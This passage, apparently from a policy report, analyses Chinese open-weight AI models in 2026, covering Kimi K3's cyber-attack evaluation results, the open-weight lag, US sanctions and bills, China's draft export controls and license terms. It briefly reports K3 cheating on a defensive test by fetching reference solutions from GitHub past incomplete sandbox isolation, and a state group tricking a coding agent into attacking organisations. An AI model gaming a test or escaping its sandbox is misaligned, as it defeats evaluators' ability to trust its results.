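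Competition then led more Chinese companies to release open weights. Hugging Face reports that Baidu, which had favoured closed models, went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each increased their releases eight- or ninefold. Once a good model is free, a company charging for a slightly worse one has few customers to lose by publishing it. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, and Webster thinks this may appeal to leaders in Beijing who want to respond to the chip controls.

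The Chinese state has encouraged the spread of open weights, though it is harder to show that the state directed it. Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in July 2026, a phrase that goes back to a 2017 government AI plan. The same month, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, which Homeland Security Newswire describes as a way to spread Chinese AI abroad. There is also an industrial motive, since developers around the world who want to run DeepSeek have a reason to consider the chips that suit it. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its spring 2026 model running the day it came out.

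Commercial motives explain the timing better than state direction. Baidu and MiniMax turned to open releases after R1 succeeded, eight years after the government plan, and companies under the same government have chosen different strategies. But the state's permission still matters. Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and he infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the 2026 releases by DeepSeek and its rivals. In his July speech, Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance that aim against openness.

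## Kimi K3 and the dispute over foreign open models in 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and on 27 July it published the weights. Sharma writes that K3 was within one generation of the best American models by independent measures. If that were true for every ability, the owners of closed models would have little left to withhold. British and American government evaluators tested whether it was true for computer attacks, the ability that had led the Commerce Department to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a month earlier.

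### The joint assessment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their joint results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. One of their tests was ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each of its 41 tasks, the model is given a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and must write an attack that uses it. A model earns a little credit for only crashing the program and the most for arbitrary code execution, which means it can run any code on the victim's machine.

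UK AISI / CAISI (2026) scored K3 at 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on these tests, had scored 24 per cent. The leading American models scored 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

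The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

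K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time needs only two. A state with enough servers could run the extra attempts, so part of the closed models' lead on this test is only that they need less computing power. Extra attempts do not help with something a model cannot do at all, and K3's zero out of 41 looks more like that. In July, then, the owners of the best closed models could still withhold the ability to turn a flaw in a well-defended program into a complete attack.

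The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. It had no defenders or defensive software, its designers had built in a route for the attacker, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. On a real network, 22 attempts would probably attract attention. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

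### Safeguards and the single benchmark

The evaluators switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, although the public versions run with safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. Full ability is the right comparison for a treaty, because it is what a coalition could withhold. But the scores exaggerate the closed model's advantage for a criminal choosing between K3 and an ordinary account with a closed model, because the closed model would refuse many requests that K3 accepts.

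The other caveat concerns K3's overall cyber score, which CAISI plots against other models' scores. K3's score is based on ExploitBench alone, because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests the evaluators could run. The other models' scores are based on more tasks and more kinds of task, so K3's has a wider margin of error. It may also be too low, since K3 came closer to the American models on the simulated network than on ExploitBench.

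Neither test measured how much of its users' activity a developer can see. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Keeping the weights closed had not stopped the group from using the model, but it did let Anthropic discover the campaign. If the same group ran K3 on its own servers, Moonshot would not be able to see how the group used it.

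### How many months behind

The open-weight lag measures gaps like these as a length of time. Researchers score models on a common scale and count the months between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks of general ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months.

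AISI's July analysis, which included GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, covered only cyber tasks. It was AISI's first public analysis on the subject, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The Decoder gives AISI's estimate as four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Mahmood (2026) cited another Epoch figure, seven months, to a House committee in April. That figure is the average gap between Chinese models and the American frontier since 2023, so it does not contradict the four-month figure.

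The lag can shorten without open models coming closer in ability, because it also depends on how fast the frontier moves. On CAISI's scale, a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points higher solves about 91 per cent. Suppose the best open model is 400 points behind. The lag is eight months if the frontier gains 50 points a month, but only four if it gains 100, although the gap in ability is the same. These monthly gains are hypothetical, but frontier models have improved quickly at computer attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding that in the eighteen months to March 2026 the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it. That speed may explain some of the fall in AISI's estimate.

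The lag also varies by ability, which a single number cannot show. K3 was close to the frontier on general measures but could not finish an exploit in V8. When no open model has an ability yet, researchers can give only a minimum lag, which grows every month until an open model gains that ability.

Another Chinese company seems to have caught up on exploits within weeks. An American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this finding in a joint report of 20 November with the select committee on China. CAISI's parent agency called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, so K3 had held that position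 for about two months.

The committee concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in computer security. But five months is within the range AISI had already given in July. The American developer also competes with Zhipu, although the government's ranking supports the claim that Zhipu's model was unusually strong. The biggest change was that more dangerous abilities could now become freely available after the usual delay. The CNAS (2026) report, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for judging risk by what Chinese systems can do as well as by how far behind they are. A treaty needs both measures, because absolute ability shows whether a release is dangerous and the lag shows how long the coalition could withhold the same ability.

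Benchmarks can make the lag look too short. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares them to take-home tests, which are fairly easy to cheat on, and calls early technical opinion of K3 lukewarm. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, K3 cheated on a test of its defensive skills by fetching the reference solutions from GitHub. The research firm Frontier Security had meant to cut it off from the internet but had blocked only incoming traffic. Estimates that measure the lag from a closed model's public release also leave out any time its developer spent using it internally beforehand.

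A lead of a few months is worth more in computer security than in some other fields, because coalition members with early access to a closed model could find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model able to exploit them. The lead helps only those who make the repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings, and older open models may be good enough for those. The House committee cites public reports that the attackers who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model.

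### Sanctions, blacklists and the industry letter

Sharma writes that after K3's release, the Trump administration was reportedly considering two measures. One was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special licenses to receive American goods and technology. The other was an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

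An Entity List designation could make it harder for Moonshot to obtain chips for its next model, but it would not remove K3 from anyone's servers. Listing also does little to prevent publication, since Zhipu was already on the list when it released its September model. Sanctions could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for hosted access, but foreigners could still download the weights for free. Only the proposed liability for hosts targeted the published model itself, and it would have applied only to American companies.

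Officials justified these threats mainly by pointing to how Moonshot had built K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of training it on Nvidia chips barred from export to China and of distilling American models on a large scale. Business Standard reported in August that Moonshot had not responded. Semafor noted that some AI experts doubted the White House's claim that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. The dates give their doubts some support. The public had access to Fable 5 for about eighteen days before K3's announcement, three in June and the rest in July. That left little time to collect answers and train on them, but it does not rule out a late round of fine-tuning or earlier distillation from older Claude models.

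Penalties for distillation would apply to a harmless model distilled from a closed one, but not to a dangerous model trained entirely on its developer's own data. A treaty meant to keep dangerous abilities from non-parties would therefore need a rule based on what a model can do.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. All three companies had a financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, Microsoft rents out servers for them, and Meta publishes its own. These interests help explain why the American industry was divided over restrictions, even though the models in question came from its Chinese competitors. They do not refute the companies' argument, because many small companies depend on the same models.

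### Anthropic's position

Business Standard reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, on the other side of the dispute, asked the government to consider restricting open releases tied to unauthorised distillation, which they regard as taking their intellectual property. Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of running large distillation campaigns against Claude, and complained to the Senate Banking Committee in a letter of 10 June, more than a month before K3 appeared.

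In principle this is narrower than opposition to open weights, because a developer that trained its model without copying could still publish it, but in practice the difference might be small. Anthropic's accusations cover several of the leading Chinese open-weight developers, so a rule that treated those accusations as proof would stop most of the releases that compete with Claude. Anthropic would gain from such a rule, which is a reason to have an independent body judge the evidence.

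The company also acted on its own in October, when it stopped users from altering their conversation history with Claude to extract its reasoning, and separated its models more strictly from one another, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, such defences could lengthen the open-weight lag without any rule on publication, though they would not prevent the use of answers already collected.

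### Disclosure instead of a ban

By mid-October, Zhou writes, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. In November, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, found that officials had still not punished Chinese AI companies. They were discussing a milder plan to make American companies disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on the Chinese model Qwen, replied that most of its AI work used American models and that it ran its few Chinese ones only through American service providers.

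The federal scheme for testing new models reportedly covers only closed models, so it largely did not address this dispute. It grew out of a June 2026 executive order that invited developers to give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, and the final text ruled out any licensing requirement. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published the resulting framework and that its exact coverage remained unclear.

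CAISI tests Chinese open models. In November 2025 it evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, but behind the leading American models. With K3, the evaluators published their results before Moonshot released the weights. This shows that a government can examine a foreign model before its weights become public, at least if the developer offers hosted access first. However, the government had no power to act on the results, and Moonshot released the weights on schedule.

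### The bills in Congress

In September, Senate negotiators were working on stronger measures. Their draft bill would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could use that power to stop an American developer from publishing a model, but it could only keep a Chinese developer's model off American services, not off the internet.

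The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes another bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would punish foreign companies that extract abilities from American models, according to PixelMind's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*, a brief news digest.

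The House report of 20 November made twelve recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these included banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and preventing federal cyber security grants from being used to pay for them. The proposals would extend the existing restrictions on DeepSeek to other Chinese developers but leave most private companies free to use the models.

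The elections of 3 November made all of this less certain. Democrats won both chambers, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help to build new models.

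Chip controls came closest to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense act. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Congress had not yet voted on the package, though it has passed a defense act every year for half a century. The three bills could slow the training of K3's successors, but they would not stop anyone from downloading K3. A non-party state other than China could still buy the chips to run it unless another rule forbade the sale.

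### What repositories and cloud hosts can block

Hugging Face, an American company, can delete a model's page, close the uploader's account and refuse downloads from named countries. It can also check new uploads against the banned file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this check misses fine-tuned or compressed copies. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. An American order also would not remove copies from ModelScope in China.

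Cloud companies could do more to restrict a model as large as K3, because few users own the hardware to run it. Many businesses pay a host to run open models for them, and the host can stop offering one. It is harder for a host to stop customers who rent a server and load their own software, because it would have to inspect what they run. Legal liability would give hosts a reason to inspect, but also a reason to refuse any model whose origin they could not establish, including harmless ones that American companies had built on Chinese weights.

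Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, supports such controls in Tech Policy Press. He wants safety reviews for both open and closed models, and a ban on those that fail. He answers the objection that bad actors would download the weights anyway by saying that they still need a repository or a cloud service, and that American law can reach the large ones. He argues that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies and users would find it as unattractive as other illegal goods. Semafor argues instead that enforcement is futile and that governments should prepare for powerful models without guardrails.

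MacCarthy has the better argument about safety inside the United States. A ban can be useful without stopping everyone, because many people who might misuse a model would not go to much trouble to get it. States are harder to stop because they have engineers and can buy or rent servers in many countries. MacCarthy himself says the difficulty lies with offshore facilities and customers, which American law cannot easily reach. A treaty ban on supplying non-parties targets those customers.

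### Why a ban at home denies nothing abroad

If the United States banned K3 outright and every American obeyed, a ministry in a non-party state could still download the weights from a Chinese repository and run them on its own machines. The ban would reduce American use without changing the supply to anyone else. It might also put Americans at a disadvantage, since they would lose a cheap model that their rivals kept.

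A ban on use may still make sense for other reasons, such as hidden faults in a model or dependence on a foreign supplier, which are the House committee's main concerns. Like the earlier bans on DeepSeek, it would keep a foreign product out, but American law has no control over a file that a Chinese company publishes in China.

An American ban could affect supply abroad only indirectly, by making publication less profitable. Moonshot gives the weights away but sells hosted access, and Sharma notes that its revenue from hosting has reportedly tripled since K3's release. Without American customers, it would earn less from each new model. The effect on publication would depend on how much of Moonshot's income comes from the United States. Chinese companies also publish to win customers elsewhere and attract investors.

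MacCarthy proposes requiring all models, including foreign ones, to meet American safety requirements before they can be sold or used in the United States, to give China a reason to negotiate joint limits. This is closer to the Montreal Protocol than a simple ban would be, because a developer could keep its access to the American market by complying, as a non-party could under paragraph 8 of Article 4. It would keep dangerous models from other countries only if the requirements covered publication everywhere, and if Chinese developers or their government valued the American market enough to accept that.

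## China's draft export controls on its own models

Chinese law can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China, which American law cannot do. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes requiring licenses to export the core technology behind the country's strongest AI models, including their weights. Developers around the world download Chinese open-weight models more than any others, so a Chinese license requirement could affect the supply of open weights more than any American measure. But the draft is lenient towards open release and does not specify whether a company would need permission to publish a model for the first time.

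### A draft catalogue and a registration duty

The two ministries maintain a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a license. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, writes that recent additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, whose world production China dominates. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government also added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American business.

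Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies to China's technology export catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require a license for the other 17, as the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains. The prohibited technologies include AI systems that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure. The core technology of large general-purpose models would require a license.

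The public could comment until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the announcement as a consultation draft. No final rule had appeared by then, so the new license requirements were not yet law.

The announcement also requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register the export with the Ministry of Commerce first, even if the export had already begun. This requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October, and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. The exporter must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected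 price, according to the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

The registration duty does not require companies to ask permission to export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe it as a way for the government to learn what companies export and to guard against risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license.

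It is unclear whether a company has to register an open release. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of the second trigger, and an open license such as the MIT License lets people abroad use the weights. The form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. But the announcement excludes AI technology that is already public. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary from late November, says it is unsettled which activities companies must register. Exporters have to judge for themselves, and a cautious developer would probably register.

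### Compute, parameters and rank

The license requirement would cover a model's weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training it better or running it faster. It would apply to any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten.

Another entry would require a license for models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list this entry separately from the parameter test, so a model with two trillion parameters would need a license whatever data its developer used. The Straits Times combines the two, as if a model had to meet both, but the other two sources read the draft in detail and are more reliable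 on this point.

The compute threshold is the same one the United States used in its 2025 rule on closed weights, and for now it would cover no Chinese model. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. They are below it partly because chips are scarce and partly because of mixture of experts, the design that lets DeepSeek-R1 use only some of its parameters for each token.

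According to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026), China Telecom trained its open-weight model Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Huawei chips, and the model uses only 17 billion of its 285 billion parameters at a time. By the usual estimate, China Telecom would have needed about 980 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold of 10^26, 66 times as many as DeepSeek used for the model underlying R1. To stay below the threshold, a developer can make a model larger without increasing the number of parameters it uses at once.

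The parameter test closes off that route because it counts all of a model's parameters. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models that meet it: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meituan and Xiaomi have models close to or above one trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass two trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

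But ChinaTalk points out that developers could release models just under the parameter limit. To do so, Moonshot would have to make K3's successor about 29 per cent smaller than K3, which might make it less capable, though better training could partly make up for this. A company with a ten-trillion-parameter model could keep it closed and distil it into an open model with 1.9 trillion parameters, much as Meta made Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. The smaller model would need a license only if it met one of the other tests.

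The ranking test is the broadest and the hardest to predict. According to ChinaTalk, it applies to a model in the top ten of public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese or foreign testing organisations or large industrial platforms. The rankings can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. A model might need a license because it came tenth on one narrow measure.

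A small, cheap model could need a license if it is heavily used. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash led OpenRouter's weekly usage ranking in late October. If officials counted OpenRouter as a large industrial platform, DeepSeek would need a license for new versions that stayed in the top ten, even though none of its models has two trillion parameters. Under these tests, Xing4.1-Preview would need a license only if it ranked highly on some measure.

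A developer cannot easily keep a good model out of the rankings, because anyone with access can test it, but it might avoid the ranking test by publishing the weights before the model is ranked. Akin says the ranking that counts is the one at the time of export, and a new model has no public ranking until someone has tested it. Outsiders had eleven days to test K3 before Moonshot published the weights. A company that published the weights on the day it announced a model could argue that the model had no rank when it was exported. The ranking test might therefore encourage developers to stop giving outsiders time to examine a model before its weights become public.

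### Which kinds of access need a license

The ministry says the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how it would treat the main ways of supplying a model that meets one of the tests. The table is based on the ministry's published answers, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints in full.

| How the company supplies the model | Proposed treatment |
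|---|---|
| Hosted access through an app, website, programming interface or software service | Not covered |
| A lightweight version that runs on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Weights on servers abroad that the company owns | Covered, but eligible for automatic authorization |
| Weights for a foreign customer to run | Covered, normally with a license |
| Open-source release | Eligible for automatic authorization |
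| Weights already public | Not covered |

The draft is nearly the opposite of the American order of June 2026, which cut off hosted access. China would control the export of a model's weights but let foreigners use the model through Chinese servers. As long as that service was available, the controls would deny foreign governments very little of what the model can do.

The exception for devices differs from the one for hosted access because the user receives weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not defined "lightweight version" in detail, and warn companies against relying on the label alone. Since two desktop computers can hold Meta's 816-billion-parameter open model, a loose definition could let a company deliver most of a restricted model's ability as a product for personal computers.

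The exclusion for public technology is also broader than automatic authorization. Akin reports that the exclusion applies to every AI entry in the draft, including prohibited technologies, while automatic authorization would be available only for restricted ones. A company could not use automatic authorization to publish a prohibited tool for making malicious code, but the draft would no longer control the tool if it were already public. The exclusion also covers Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

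Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute says the rules could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies (cited in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). This is a real risk when a developer wants to give a cloud company the weights before releasing them publicly. After the release, the company can download the weights like anyone else and run them without a partnership.

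### Whether a first release needs permission

The exclusion covers technology already in the public domain, which a new model is not when its developer decides to publish it. The ministry also lists open-sourcing among the exports that could receive automatic authorization, which would be unnecessary if publishing a model removed it from control. The most likely reading is therefore that the developer of a restricted model would have to file before first releasing it, while people who later copied or reposted the weights would not.

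The draft does not fully settle whether its public-domain exclusion covers a model's first open release or only what happens afterwards. A developer could argue that the release itself puts the model in the public domain, so the controls never apply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, which says that technologies that entered the public domain through open-source release are exempt, could support either reading. The final rule could remove the ambiguity by specifying which one applies.

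The ordinary licensing procedure would not suit an open release. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that an exporter must apply for a letter of intent before serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, and officials have 30 business days to decide. After signing the contract, the exporter applies for the license, and that review can take another 15 business days. Together the two reviews could take nine weeks, longer than K3 remained the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A company that posts weights for everyone also has no buyer to negotiate with and no contract to submit.

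Automatic authorization would avoid these problems. The ministry says this would "basically" let companies export as soon as they report the export. Shivam reports that a ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance for open-source technology, but also that Colville thinks it is unclear what this would mean in practice.

If officials cleared every filing immediately, non-party states could get new Chinese weights as easily as before. The government would have a record of each release but would not prevent any. The American encryption rule of January 2000, which required only a notice, had much the same effect.

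The filing requirement could still become a way to control releases. Automatic authorization would not cover prohibited technologies, so officials might stop a release if they found that the model was prohibited. But they would need time to test it, and immediate clearance would leave them none. The ministry could also decide later that open releases of restricted models no longer qualified for automatic authorization. Because companies would already be filing, this would be a much smaller step than creating a new control system.

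If a developer published a model's weights without filing, the government could punish the developer but could not recall the weights. To prevent this, a coalition would need to require a waiting period before publication, have evaluators test the model during that period, and set penalties large enough to make developers wait.

### What developers did after the announcement

On 17 November, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Users could not download the full model or adapt it on their own computers. Most people download much smaller models, so the decision affected few downloads, but it withheld the kind of Qwen model most relevant to a treaty on advanced AI.

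Ding and Anderson present the release as one of several cautious steps by Chinese developers after the export proposal. They give no explanation from Alibaba, and the order of events does not prove that the draft caused it. Alibaba had already kept flagship models closed in 2025, when it offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only as hosted services. It also earns money when customers use its strongest model on Alibaba Cloud instead of running a free copy elsewhere. Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights in April, although the United States had no comparable rule.

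The draft may still have influenced the decision. The proposed controls clearly exclude hosted access, but the procedure for open releases is not yet certain, so a cautious legal department might prefer to keep a very large model closed until the final rule appears. However, a promise of automatic authorization gives a company less reason to hold back than a real risk of refusal would.

Other companies continued to publish. Soha's Vietnamese news article *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that former OpenAI researcher Will DePue examined the published weights of six Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro, in a study dated 12 November, so the K3.1-Pro weights seem to have been public by then. If Moonshot released them after 16 October, the draft did not deter a company whose previous model was above the parameter limit. China Telecom's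 Xing4.1-Preview was reported in late November, but it is so far below the limit that its release is weak evidence of how companies would treat a restricted model.

ChinaTalk argues that the draft also gives companies an incentive to rush out models that would meet one of its tests, because weights made public before the rule is final would not be covered. The incentive should be greatest for developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose next models may exceed two trillion parameters.

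There is no good evidence so far that such a rush took place. Chinese companies published models frequently throughout 2026, so a few releases in November are not unusual. Better evidence would be several models above two trillion parameters appearing within weeks, or companies publishing versions they had not finished testing. Training a model of that size takes months, which limits how far a company can bring a release forward. A company also has little reason to hurry if it expects automatic authorization.

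### What Beijing may want from the controls

The Ministry of Commerce calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describe it as a normal update that protects national security and prevents the loss of core technology. Ryan Etzcorn, of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, told The Straits Times that the revision was "more than routine maintenance" because it covers industries in which China has a growing advantage.

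One explanation is that Beijing wants to protect intellectual property, which ChinaTalk considers the main purpose of the controls on frontier models. Foreign customers can use a hosted model without seeing how it works, but anyone who obtains the source code and training methods can learn from them. The registration duty for companies that come under foreign control also fits this explanation. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the deal was reversed after a Chinese security review. In ChinaTalk's view, the new controls would let the government block similar deals through export law.

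Lenient treatment of open releases can be consistent with this aim. A company that publishes a model's weights and architecture can still keep its training data and code, which a competitor would often need to build a better model. The draft would make it harder to sell that data and code privately abroad, while letting companies continue to win users with open weights.

The ministry emphasises security, saying that non-state groups could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that China wants AI to remain under human control. The proposed ban on exporting tools for malicious code fits this explanation. The tests for general-purpose models fit it much less well, because parameter counts and usage rankings measure size and popularity, not danger. The tests could exempt a dangerous model because it ranked eleventh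 in usage and require a license for a harmless one because many people used it. The exception for hosted access is also hard to explain on security grounds alone, since an attacker may be able to misuse a hosted model.

A third explanation is bargaining power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) suggests that regulators are looking for new sources of leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on Chinese rare earths. Two commentaries link the draft to American chip controls. The Taiwanese 聯合新聞網's *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片* calls it a response to them, and 香港01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), from Hong Kong, argues that China now has technologies of its own to bargain with. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the draft as a sign that Beijing wants to show it could stop the supply of open models, though it is not doing so.

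Protecting intellectual property explains most details of the model controls, including the freedom to sell hosted access. The controls could still give China bargaining power, because a government can threaten to use a licensing system it set up for other reasons. However, the evidence comes from a draft and from outside observers, and the officials who wrote the draft may have had different aims for different entries.

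A threat to withhold models would also be weaker than a threat to withhold rare earths, which factories have to keep buying. China could withhold only future models, and foreign users could switch to another supplier if one published something similar.

The ministry also promises to ease technology exports for cooperation among members of the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. This is closer to a treaty's distinction between parties and non-parties than anything in the American controls of 2025 and 2026. But it would matter little for published weights, and more for unpublished models, training methods and technical help.

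China has already used trade to pressure a particular country. ChinaTalk reports that China slowed customs clearance for tunnel-boring machines bound for India because it believed India was using them near the disputed border. Chinese officials could not withhold an openly published model from India alone. They would have to stop releasing the weights openly and license them to selected recipients, so developers in friendly countries would lose free access too.

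## License clauses on territory and use as a substitute for export control

Once a Chinese company posts weights openly, officials in Beijing cannot keep them from India while leaving them available to other countries. A license can exclude India on paper, because a developer can post a file for the whole world but grant rights only in some countries or only for civilian uses. Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have both published models on such terms. If the terms worked, a coalition could let its developers keep publishing weights and still deny their models to non-parties.

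### Llama's terms

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) gives users a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and redistribute the model, subject to conditions. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the agreement, prohibits military uses, warfare, espionage and work in nuclear industries. The ban names no country, so it applied equally to American and Chinese forces until Meta made exceptions for US defense agencies. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and others to write in if the terms prohibit their intended use. It promises to consider each case, so Meta, rather than a government, decides which armed forces may use Llama.

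Users must also obey applicable law, including "trade compliance laws and regulations". Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* contains the same clause. The clause only repeats duties that users already have and adds no export restriction of its own. American export rules mostly do not cover published weights, so users often have no export duty for the clause to repeat. It matters more where another law applies, such as sanctions against a particular buyer.

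A company needs separate permission from Meta to use a Llama model if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. Meta may refuse for any reason. The test applies once per version, so a company that grows past 700 million later keeps its rights to that version. Fortune (2023) described the original clause, in the Llama 2 license, as a move to exclude rivals. The clause does not affect a defense ministry, which has no products with that many users.

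Llama's territorial clause covers only multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. Meta does not license these models to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies whose principal place of business is there. Anyone in the EU may still use a finished product that contains such a model.

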